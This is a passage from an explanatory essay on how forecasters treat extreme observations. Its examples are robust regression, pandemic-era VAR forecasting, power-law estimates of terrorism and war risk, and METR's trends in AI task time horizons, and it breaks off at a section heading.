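| Let the variance rise that year | 12.7 | The average was the same, but the noise was temporarily much larger |

The dummy variable here equals 1 in the sixth year and 0 in every other year. The model is count = μ + d × dummy, and the least-squares estimates of μ and d minimize the sum of squared errors. Whatever μ is, setting d to 90 − μ makes the sixth year's error zero, so only the other nine years affect the estimate of μ. Adding the dummy therefore gives the same μ as deleting the sixth year, and in a regression with more variables it gives the same coefficients as deletion. The estimate of d also measures how unusual the sixth year was, which is 77.3 above the average of the other nine.

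Least squares gives extreme values a lot of influence because an error of 70 counts 4,900 times as much as an error of 1. The statistician Peter Huber proposed a loss that grows more slowly for large errors. For an error e and a chosen cutoff c, it is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ c, and c|e| − c²/2 if |e| > c

This amounts to giving an observation full weight if its error, e, is within the cutoff, c, and a weight of c/|e| otherwise. With a cutoff of 5, the count of 90 gets about 6.5 percent of the weight of an ordinary year. If the count had been 900, the forecast would still be 13.2.

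Letting the variance rise means assuming that the noise in the extreme year had s times its usual standard deviation, which gives that year a weight of 1/s². The table uses s = 30, so the weight is 1/900 and the result is almost the same as deleting the year.

All the treatments except keeping the 90 give forecasts between 12.7 and 13.2, but the ranges around those forecasts can be very different. The standard deviation of the counts is 24.6 with the extreme year and 2.9 without it.

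### How one observation can set a slope

Suppose a shop ran 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 adverts in five successive weeks and sold 2, 1, 4, 1 and 2 lamps. The best line through these points is flat at 2 lamps, so the adverts seem to make no difference. In the sixth week the shop ran 9 adverts and sold 14 lamps. The best line is now

sales = −2 + 1.5 × adverts

For a week with 7 adverts, the forecast rises from 2 lamps to 8.5, entirely because of one week.

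The extreme week is hard to spot from the errors of the new line. It pulled the line so close to itself that its error is only 2.5, smaller than the error of 3.5 in the fifth week. Huber's loss doesn't help much either. With a cutoff of 4, it gives exactly the same line because every error is within the cutoff. The week has so much influence because its number of adverts is far from those of the other weeks, but Huber's loss only reduces the weight of points far from the line. It is safer to refit the line without the week and see how much the slope changes.

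### April 2020

The American unemployment rate rose by 10.3 percentage points to 14.7 percent in April 2020, and payrolls fell by 20.5 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020). Both were the largest monthly changes on record, in series that began in 1948 for unemployment and 1939 for payrolls.

The unemployment figure was a real extreme, but it also contained a measurement error. When workplaces had closed, interviewers recorded many of the workers as employed but absent, although the instructions were to count them as unemployed. Without this mistake, the rate could have been almost 5 percentage points higher, before seasonal adjustment. A forecaster who assumed that such a high rate must be partly an error would have corrected it in the wrong direction.

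Automatic rules for finding outliers were not much help in pandemic data. One common rule flags any value more than five or ten interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the data) from the median. The five-range version flagged pandemic outliers in payroll growth but none in the unemployment rate. *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) uses the ten-range version but exempts the pandemic, because the shock affected most series at once and removing it piecemeal could lose important information.

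Many economists forecast with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables in the model. A simplified example shows how April's job losses distorted forecasts. Suppose a model predicts each month's change in payrolls as b times the previous month's change. In 400 earlier pairs of consecutive months, the typical change is 0.2 million jobs, and the least-squares estimate of b is 0.5. Payrolls then fall by 0.88 million in March and 20.5 million in April. Adding this one pair raises the estimate of b to about 1.6, so the model now predicts that each fall will be followed by a larger one. It forecasts a loss of another 32 million jobs in May.

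Real models produced similar errors. In *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) fitted a VAR with constant variance to data up to April. The model's central forecast was for payrolls to shrink in May at an annualized rate of 136 percent, or roughly 11 percent in one month. In versions that let the variance change, the forecasts were for annualized falls of about 18 and 20 percent.

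### Three remedies

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, let the variance rise in the pandemic months. They multiply the model's random shocks by a factor s, which is 1 before March 2020 and has a separate value in each of March, April and May. After that it shrinks towards 1:

s = 1 + (s_May − 1) × ρᵏ

where k is the number of months since May. Their model covers American employment, consumption and prices from December 1988. The best estimates of s were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. Ordinary models of changing variance learn from past fluctuations how much the variance can move, so they would struggle with a jump this large. Lenza and Primiceri avoid the problem because they already know when it happened.

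Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, deleted the extreme observations by estimating the coefficients of an existing model of 11 American series from data that ended in January 2020. They published a forecast every month from April 2020 to August 2021, so they could not adjust the forecasts with hindsight. For future work, they recommend leaving out only March to June 2020.

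Carriero and his co-authors estimate which months are outliers instead of specifying them in advance. In their 16-variable model, the size of each shock depends on a volatility that changes slowly and an outlier factor that affects only one month. The factor is usually 1, but with a small probability it takes a value between 2 and 20. Their preferred version also allows smaller, more frequent jumps.

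In *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021), the economist Serena Ng added indicators of the pandemic to the model. This method keeps the extreme observations and adjusts for their cause, similar to subtracting the effect of El Niño from temperatures. It requires a good measure of the cause.

### Effects on the coefficients

All three remedies give the first pandemic months little influence on the coefficients. With an s of 70, April's weight is 1/4,900, which would keep b at 0.50 in the payroll example.

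When Lenza and Primiceri treated March to May 2020 as ordinary months, those three months out of 378 were enough to make the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grow without limit. When they allowed those months a larger variance, the estimates were very similar to those from a model that left the three months out. Lenza and Primiceri therefore consider deletion acceptable for estimating coefficients. *Pandemic Priors* treats deletion as the extreme case in which dummy variables absorb everything unusual about those months. In its empirical test, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic.

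Deleting extreme observations also assumes that the economy still works as it did before. Schorfheide and Song point out that if the pandemic had changed the relations between variables, forecasters should have kept the new data and perhaps given less weight to the old. Carriero's team found that most coefficients barely changed through early 2021 when the model allowed the variance to change, but there was too little data for a formal test.

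### Where the forecast starts

An extreme value also affects a forecast that starts from it. Suppose the normal unemployment rate is 4 percent and 97 percent of any gap from it remains after a month. Starting from April's rate of 14.7 percent, the forecast for a year later is 4 + 0.97¹² × 10.7, or about 11.4 percent. Deleting April from the data used to estimate the 97 percent does not remove this effect, because the forecast still starts from April's rate.

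Schorfheide and Song left pandemic data out when they estimated their model's coefficients, so the coefficients reflected a period in which recessions faded slowly. This is partly why their early forecasts failed. In May 2020 the model predicted that unemployment would stay above 13 percent until the end of 2021, but it fell below 6 percent by mid-2021. Professional forecasters expected a faster recovery and were much closer.

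In the Bureau's report, 18.1 million of the 23.1 million people unemployed in April said they were on temporary layoff, a sign that the usual pattern might not hold. The total unemployment rate does not separate these people from the rest of the unemployed.

From July 2020 the model was about as accurate as the professional forecasters, and it forecast economic output in the second half of the year better than they did. Its July forecast of unemployment was still too high, and the actual rate fell below its 90 percent range. Deleting the extreme observations worked well once the economy had begun to recover, but it could not be used to predict how quickly the recovery would come.

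A forecaster can also treat the extreme value as missing at the start of the forecast and replace it with the model's estimate. In the example above, the forecast would then start close to March's rate of 4.4 percent and be about 4.3 percent a year later. This makes sense if the value is an error or its effect has already ended, but in April 2020 millions of people really had lost their jobs.

### How wide the range should be

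The remedies differ most in the uncertainty they attach to a forecast. Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". For example, they thought the forecast ranges for consumer spending were probably too narrow when based on data ending in February. But they had no data after May 2020, so their estimate of how long the extra uncertainty would last depended entirely on their assumption about ρ. With their central value of 0.8, shocks would still be about six times their normal size in November 2020 and 2.3 times in May 2021.

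Schorfheide and Song later tested this method in their own model against three alternatives: using all the data, stopping in January 2020, and dropping March to June 2020. For forecasts made in January and July 2021, all four gave similar central estimates of unemployment and inflation. But Lenza and Primiceri's method gave much wider ranges, and Schorfheide and Song judged its range for economic output unreasonably wide. The estimated variance was falling too slowly, even with more data. In the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), Lenza and Primiceri wrote only that dropping the data "may underestimate uncertainty".

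The objection to the wide ranges is plausible but hard to confirm. About one outcome in ten should fall outside a good 90 percent range, but Schorfheide and Song had only 17 monthly forecasts, many of which covered the same quarters, so they judged the ranges from charts.

Carriero's team tried to separate brief noise from a lasting rise in uncertainty. Their measure of the volatility of payroll growth was below 10 before the pandemic. A model in which volatility could change only slowly estimated it at close to 60 in April 2020 and forecast that it would stay there. Their preferred model estimated April's volatility at about 90 but attributed most of this to a one-month outlier, and the lasting part peaked at roughly 12. Its forecast ranges were therefore much narrower than the simpler model's. Treating outliers as missing values usually narrowed the ranges further, and adding a dummy variable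 for every month of the pandemic made them the narrowest.

The models that allowed for outliers did best when scored by the probability each model had given to the next month's outcome, from March 2020 to February 2021. The model that treated extreme observations as missing did far worse than the model with slowly changing volatility, because it made no allowance for further outliers. With March to June 2020 left out of the scoring, the models that allowed for outliers did about as well as the model with slowly changing volatility. Their advantage came from allowing for extreme months while these were happening, so the scores are weak evidence about forecast ranges in calmer times.

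For 1975 to 2017, modelling outliers hardly changed the accuracy of central forecasts, but it improved forecasts of the whole range of outcomes by 2 to 6 percent one year ahead and by up to 15 percent two years ahead. The gains were largest for personal income, which had often had outliers before. In one version of the model, income had a 3.2 percent chance of a large outlier each month, or about a one-in-three chance of at least one in a year. For payrolls, the chance was about 1.1 percent a month, or one in eight over a year. Deleting past outliers from a series that often has them removes evidence that more will probably come.

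### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Schorfheide and Song's forecasts from October and December 2020 put inflation at around 2 percent throughout 2021. The professional forecasters made similar predictions, and both missed the rise that followed. The treatment of spring 2020 can't explain much of this error, since all four treatments still gave similar central forecasts in January 2021. The later inflation was a different shock from the 2020 collapse, so forecasters could not have predicted it by reweighting the data from the collapse.

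A forecaster could still have given a range wide enough to include higher inflation. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, tested forecasts of this kind for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They recorded where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution. If the distributions are right, a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. They repeated the test as new data arrived, because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel out forecasts that are too high in a later one.

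The Bayesian VARs tested tended to give forecast ranges that were too narrow. They failed badly during the euro area's inflation surge after the pandemic, and also in the United States during the 2008 financial crisis. Since the problem also appeared before 2020, the treatment of pandemic data can't be the only cause. Simpler methods, such as forecasting that inflation will stay at its latest value with a normal distribution around it, generally gave satisfactory ranges.

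*A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) provides some support for letting the variance change. It compares forecasts for ten monetary and fiscal variables. The best models, both one quarter and one year ahead, let the variance change but treated a constant variance as the default. But the main comparison was between two ways of modelling a changing variance, so it provides little evidence on whether deleting a few months of data would have done worse.

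### Air travel after 9/11

A single event can cause both a temporary shock and a lasting shift. Ito and Lee's *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks* (2003) used monthly data from 1986 to 2003 to study demand for American air travel. It found a temporary fall of more than 30 percent and a continuing fall equal to about 7.4 percent of pre-attack demand. The continuing fall had not faded by November 2003, and neither the economy nor the season could explain it. *The Impact of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2006), a briefing from the airlines' trade association, IATA, also reports that several studies found a large temporary fall and a significant permanent one, and mentions added security measures as part of the cause.

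Suppose demand was 100 before the attacks, the two falls are added together, and the temporary one shrinks each month to 70 percent of its size the month before. The 70 percent figure is invented, but the sizes of the falls are close to Ito and Lee's estimates.

| Months after the attacks | Demand | Forecast if the whole fall is a one-off | Forecast if the whole fall is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
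| 3 | 82.3 | 100 | 62.6 |
| 6 | 89.1 | 100 | 62.6 |
| 12 | 92.2 | 100 | 62.6 |

After a year, treating the whole fall as a one-off makes the forecast about 8 too high, and treating it as permanent makes it about 30 too low. The error of the one-off forecast shrinks as travel recovers but never reaches zero.

To estimate both effects, an analyst can include one variable that changes from 0 to 1 at the attacks and stays there, and another that starts at 1 and fades. In the first month both variables equal 1, so the analyst can estimate only the sum of the two effects. The effects become easier to separate as the second variable fades. After 12 months it has fallen to 0.014, and nearly all of the remaining gap is the lasting shift.

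The right treatment of an extreme observation depends on the series as well as the event. The attacks of September 2001 caused a single enormous spike in terrorism deaths and a drop in air travel that lasted beyond that month. An analyst who deletes the month from both records may get a reasonable estimate of deaths in an ordinary year, but will overestimate air travel if the forecast relies on the average from before the attacks.

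### Choosing a treatment

The right treatment also depends on whether the forecast is of a typical value or of a range.

| What the extreme value is | Forecast of a typical value | Forecast of a range |
|---|---|---|
| An error | Correct it, or delete it if that is impossible | The same |
| A one-off | Delete it or give it very little weight, and check that the forecast does not start from it | Widen the range for as long as the aftermath may last |
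| The start of a new level | Keep it, and let the level shift | The same, with extra uncertainty about the new level |
| A recurring risk | Give it less weight, or use a median | Keep it, and estimate how often such values occur and how large they can be |

As with terrorism deaths, a forecast of an expected total must include recurring extremes. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the largest value so far may be a poor guide to how large the next extreme could be.

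When an extreme value has just arrived, more than one explanation may be possible. Suppose that, of the three earlier forecasts for the year after the 90, the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to 10 (a one-off), 30 percent to 66 (a temporary change) and 20 percent to 90 (a new level). The weighted average is about 43, which is not close to any of the three. Reporting all three forecasts with their chances, and a range that includes both 10 and 90, is more useful than reporting the average alone.

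## Could the extreme event be part of the normal pattern?

Some processes normally produce many small events and, very rarely, an enormous one. If terrorism works like this, an attack that kills thousands is part of the normal pattern even though most attacks kill few people, and the sizes of the smaller attacks can help estimate the chance of another 9/11. Researchers have used the same reasoning to ask whether the absence of a third world war shows that the world has become more peaceful.

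### Heavy tails and power laws

No adult is twice as tall as the average adult, so adding one person to a crowd barely changes its average height. In a distribution with a heavy tail, very large values are rare but common enough to dominate totals and averages. The usual model is the power law, in which values near x become rarer in proportion to x^(−α) above some minimum x_min. The chance that a value is at least x is then

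P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(1 − α)

Suppose x_min is 10 and α is 2.4, which is close to the estimates for terrorist attacks. Of the attacks that kill at least 10 people, 1 in 25 kills at least 100, and 1 in 630 kills at least 1,000. Each tenfold increase in size makes attacks 25 times rarer, however large they already are. Under an exponential distribution with the same average, whose tail is not heavy, attacks that kill at least 100 are almost as common (1 in 37), but the chance of an attack killing at least 1,000 is less than 1 in 100 million billion. Two models can therefore give similar probabilities for nearly all the data but very different ones for the extremes.

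In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a world in which the heights of Americans follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would see long runs of tiny people, then a giant who changed the average of the measurements so far.

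The exponent α determines how reliable an average is. If α is above 3, both the mean and the variance are finite. Between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the variance calculated from the data keeps growing as the record gets longer. At 2 or below, the mean is infinite too.

With an α of 2.4, the average does settle, but slowly. Collecting 100 times as many observations makes its random error only about 3.7 times smaller, rather than the usual 10 times.

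Most short records also understate the average because they miss the rare, deadliest attacks, though a few overstate it greatly. In the example above, the true average is 35 deaths per attack. Only 1 attack in 2,600 kills as many people as died in New York on 9/11, but such attacks cause 11 percent of all deaths in the long run. A record of 100 attacks has a 96 percent chance of containing none of them.

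### Estimating the chance of a 9/11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They asked how likely it was that at least one attack in that period would kill 2,749 people or more, the reported death toll in New York on 9/11. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove 9/11 from the data, so that it cannot raise its own estimated chance. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.
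2. Make a new record of the same length by drawing attacks at random from the real one, with replacement.
3. Fit a model to the larger attacks in the new record, usually those with at least 10 deaths. Use it to calculate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and average the results.

They used three models because a statistical test could not show which fitted best. The stretched exponential and the log-normal can look like a power law over a wide range, but their tails eventually thin out faster.

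| Model | Chance per attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 0.000027 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, minimum estimated from the data | 0.000035 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 0.000016 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 0.000009 | 11% | 6–17% |

A short calculation comes close to the first row. About 7.5 percent of the attacks killed at least 10 people. According to the power law, the chance that such an attack kills at least 2,749 is 274.9^(−1.4), or 0.000385. Multiplying the two gives 0.000029 per attack, close to the 0.000027 that Clauset and Woodard got by resampling. With their figure, the chance of at least one such attack among 13,274 is

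1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

They concluded that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, since an event with an 11 to 35 percent chance is not surprising.

Data from before 9/11 lead to a similar conclusion. Using only attacks before 1998, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 48 percent chance of at least one attack on this scale, with an interval of 31 to 61 percent. An analyst could in principle have made this estimate before 9/11. The early records contain mainly international attacks, which tend to be deadlier, so the higher figure does not show that the risk later fell.

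A chance of 11 to 35 percent over 40 years is about 0.3 to 1.1 percent a year for the whole world, if the risk is the same every year. That is lower than the 1 in 51 (about 2 percent) from the American record, but higher than the zero that results from starting the data on 12 September 2001. The next such attack could also be much larger than 9/11. In the power-law model, attacks with at least 2,749 deaths kill about 9,600 people on average.

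### The same data with a higher threshold

The journal published several replies alongside the paper. Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, used the same data, also without 9/11, but fitted a more flexible model called the generalized Pareto distribution. For an attack above a threshold μ, the chance of at least x deaths is

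(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. The power law is the special case in which σ = μξ. At a ξ of zero the tail is exponential, and below zero there is a maximum possible size.

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of a 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 0.089 | 0.031–0.183 |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0–0.071 |
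| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 | 0–0.002 |

With the threshold at 10, the result is close to Clauset and Woodard's lowest estimate. With the threshold at 100, 9/11 looks almost impossible.

Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off between bias and variance as choosing how far back the data should go. Reich and Porter compare small and large attacks to thunderstorms and tropical storms. Thunderstorms cause most heavy rain, but data on them may be of little use for predicting the extreme rainfall that tropical storms bring. Likewise, a shooting with 10 deaths may be a poor guide to an attack that requires years of planning. Their diagnostic plots suggested that a threshold of 10 was too low for their model, but a threshold of 100 leaves only 33 attacks from which to estimate the chance of an attack five times larger than any of them.

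Removing 9/11 also matters more at the higher threshold. In Reich and Porter's model, attacks above 100 deaths exceed that threshold by about 95 deaths on average. Adding 9/11 to the 33 others would raise this average to about 170. The power law is much less sensitive, because its exponent depends on the logarithms of the death tolls:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

Adding 9/11 to the 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths would change the estimate of α only from 2.40 to 2.39.

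Both analyses are defensible. Clauset and Woodard assumed that all attacks above 10 deaths follow one pattern, which let them use many attacks and gave fairly stable answers. Reich and Porter assumed less about the shape of the tail, so their answer depended on a few large attacks. They did not call the original analysis inappropriate, and they noted that the power law's results depend far less on the threshold. They also quoted other statisticians as saying that extrapolating beyond the data "requires an act of faith" in the model.

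I think the higher estimates are more useful for planning, since 9/11 did happen and a model that treats it as nearly impossible is probably wrong about how likely extreme attacks are. This is a reason to reject the estimate of zero, but it doesn't favor 30 percent over 9 percent.

In Clauset and Woodard's results for economically developed countries, the estimated chance of an attack on the scale of 9/11 depended heavily on the minimum attack size used. It was 3 percent when their method set the minimum from the data and 23 percent when they fixed it at 10 deaths.

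The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in a reply with the same title, tested the resampling method on simulated data where they knew the true chance. In four of six set-ups, the 90 percent intervals contained the true chance about 90 percent of the time. In the other two, they contained it only 64 and 71 percent of the time.

### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 between 2012 and 2021, this time with 9/11 included in the data. The ranges below cover the three models.

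| Deadly attacks per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4–12% | 88–96% |
| 2,000 | 19–46% | 54–81% |
| 10,000 | 64–94% | 6–36% |

The number of attacks affects the forecast more than the choice of model does, and it is hard to predict. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The forecast assumes that each extra attack is equally likely to be a catastrophe. The share of attacks with at least 10 deaths stayed near 8 percent as the number rose, which supports the assumption for moderately large attacks. But the assumption may not hold for attacks as large as 9/11, because a thousand more roadside bombs in a war zone may not make another one much more likely.

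No single attack in those ten years killed as many people as 9/11. The Islamic State's massacres of Yazidis in Iraq in August 2014 may have killed thousands, but over many days and in many places.

A quiet decade is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose someone had given even odds to the power law, under which the chance of an attack in the decade was 46 percent, and to the view that such attacks were practically impossible. After ten years without one, they should still think the power law has a 35 percent chance of being right. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of seeing no such attack under the power law would fall below 5 percent only after about five decades. One quiet decade would be strong evidence against the power law only if there had been close to 10,000 deadly attacks a year.

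### Have great wars become less likely?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence had declined. One chapter covers the "Long Peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the absence of wars between great powers since 1945. Wars between developed countries also fell almost to zero.

The sizes of wars have an even heavier tail than those of terrorist attacks. Clauset analysed 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. They ranged from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to more than 16 million in the Second World War. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated a power-law exponent of 1.53, which implies an infinite mean. The real mean is finite, since a war cannot kill more people than are alive, but the average of a short record is a nearly useless estimate of it.

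Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, objected that the peace since 1945 is too short to show a decline. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in 60 years is about 52 percent. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the frequency of large conflicts over the last 500 years.

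They then estimated how far the average in the record falls short of the true one. They stretched the scale of deaths so that the death of all 7.2 billion people alive in 2015 corresponded to infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed distribution, and converted the result back. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, after adjusting for world population growth, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the estimated true average was 36.9 million. The estimate assumes that the pattern continues up to wars that kill billions, which no data can confirm. Using the recorded average also requires a strong assumption, that no war will be larger than the largest so far.

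### Pinker's reply

Pinker had already answered an earlier essay by Taleb with *Fooled by Belligerence*, in which he agreed that war deaths have a heavy tail and that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war. He said the Long Peace was a fact about the past and not a forecast. He also distinguished the chance of a war from its possible size, since wars could become less likely while the worst imaginable war becomes more destructive.

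His main argument for a real change uses evidence other than the dates and death tolls of wars. Countries had cut conscription and the share of their income spent on the military, developed states no longer planned wars against each other, and conquest of territory had almost disappeared. Many scholars had pointed to such changes decades earlier, so they were not looking for explanations after an unusually long run of luck.

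This is the right kind of evidence when the main series is too short, though such changes can reverse. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for example, was an attempt at conquest and started a very large war between states.

In 2016 Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied to Cirillo and Taleb. They argued that nobody can conclude that the distribution stayed the same after the Second World War without comparing the periods immediately before and after it, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019).

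### How long must the peace last?

Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the starting years of all 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. Sixty-two percent of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

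He then extended the record into the future to estimate when the postwar pattern would become statistically distinguishable from chance. That would take another 100 to 140 years, according to his 2018 paper, quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even with no large wars after 2003, the date would come only a few decades earlier.

The long wait mostly shows how little this test can detect. The rate of large wars in the data had halved, but the test would need more than 160 years of peace in total to confirm the decline. Clauset accepts that a change may have occurred, but thinks it cannot have been dramatic. He told Nautilus, in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need less time.

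The 62 percent also allows the quiet period to begin at any date, much like the search for slow periods in the temperature record, but Pinker had reasons for choosing 1945. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 wars between states since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, five or fewer would be large about 6 percent of the time. By this rough figure, chance looks like a much less likely explanation. But 6 percent is too low if people noticed the peace partly because it followed the deadliest war on record, so the true figure is probably between 6 and 62 percent.

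### Later evidence

More recent studies have mostly found a change. Fagan and colleagues used a method that looks for changes at any date without assuming a particular distribution. They first tested it on simulated power-law data. In their main dataset, which also includes civil and colonial wars, they found changes just before the First World War and just after the Second, and possible changes around the 1830s and in 1994. Their results suggest an unusually violent period from about 1910 to 1950 between calmer ones. The decades since 1950 could therefore be more peaceful than the period of the world wars but no more peaceful than the 19th century.

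In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change. Hjort told the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference in deaths before and after was clear. Including smaller wars gives the test more data, but as with terrorist attacks, a change among smaller wars may not extend to the largest.

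The answer also depends on whether researchers divide deaths by the world's population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the number of war deaths, but a likely decline from 1947 relative to population. Clauset objects that the population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars are as frequent and deadly as before. Dividing by population also implies that a larger population in Canada should make a war in Yemen deadlier. The objection is a good one if the question is whether the process that generates wars has changed. But someone who wants to know an average person's risk of dying in a war has to divide by population.

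A 2025 study by Clauset and colleagues helps explain why war deaths have such a heavy tail. They measured how battle deaths changed from one year of a war to the next, using data from 1946 to 2008. Deaths could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year, and such rises were about as likely as equally large falls. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and annual deaths rise tenfold in each of the next two, the total after three years is 111,000. Models without escalation produced too few large wars. Civil wars tended to become less intense once they were very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The evidence on wars between states is thin, since only 18 in these data lasted more than a year.

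If very large wars are mostly ordinary wars that escalated, a forecaster should not treat them as a separate kind of event. Fewer wars would mean fewer chances of escalation, but each war could still become very large. Clauset's model, which assumes no change since 1823, gives a 43 percent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years. If wars became half as frequent but their sizes followed the same distribution, the chance would be about 25 percent.

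## Which past period best predicts the pace of AI progress?

Forecasters of AI progress have only a few years of data, and growth has been much faster in the later years. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR published the first series in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Trends fitted to later years give much shorter doubling times.

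### From task scores to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses mostly software tasks:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times is the length of the task. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI model attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the attempts.
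3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of t minutes, α reflects the model's ability and β is the rate at which longer tasks get harder. The chance is 50 percent when log₂(t) = α/β. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the time horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The same model would complete 78 percent of half-hour tasks and 23 percent of tasks that take a person eight and a half hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI models usually finish much faster than people.

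METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of models' horizons against their release dates, using only models that set a record when they came out. A slope of two doublings a year means a doubling time of half a year. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, which fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth.

### The start date and the tasks

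In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are the doubling times:

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time. The new tasks shorten it by about another fifth in the two later periods. METR did not retest the three oldest models, so both figures for the period starting in 2019 use the old estimates for them.

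The new tasks changed the trend because they lowered the estimated horizons of earlier models and raised those of later ones. Estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty. In March 2026 it also corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so January's figures are not exact.

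### A forecast for November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and in January METR estimated its time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 170 to 729. For a doubling time of d days, the forecast for 350 days later is

320 × 2^(350/d) minutes

| Trend since | Forecast | Range from the starting interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18 hours | 10–42 hours |
| 2023 | 34 hours | 18–78 hours |
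| 2024 | 82 hours | 44–188 hours |

The highest forecast is 4.5 times the lowest. The uncertainty about the starting model is almost as large, since the top of its interval is 4.3 times the bottom.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 110 days. The trend since 2023 came closest to predicting the measured horizon. The trend since 2024 predicted a horizon three times too high, although its doubling time was about as close to the new one as that of the trend since 2023.

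This comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again. The new tasks are harder, and the change in January had already moved some horizons by more than half. The old set also had few tasks left that the best models could not do. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Starting from Opus 4.5 adds error, because a model that has just set a record is more likely than most to have been lucky in the test. Working backwards from 27 hours at a doubling every 110 days gives a horizon of about three hours for November 2025. That is a little over half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, but still just inside that estimate's interval. A forecaster could reduce this error by starting from the fitted line instead of from one model.

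### Predictions of a slowdown

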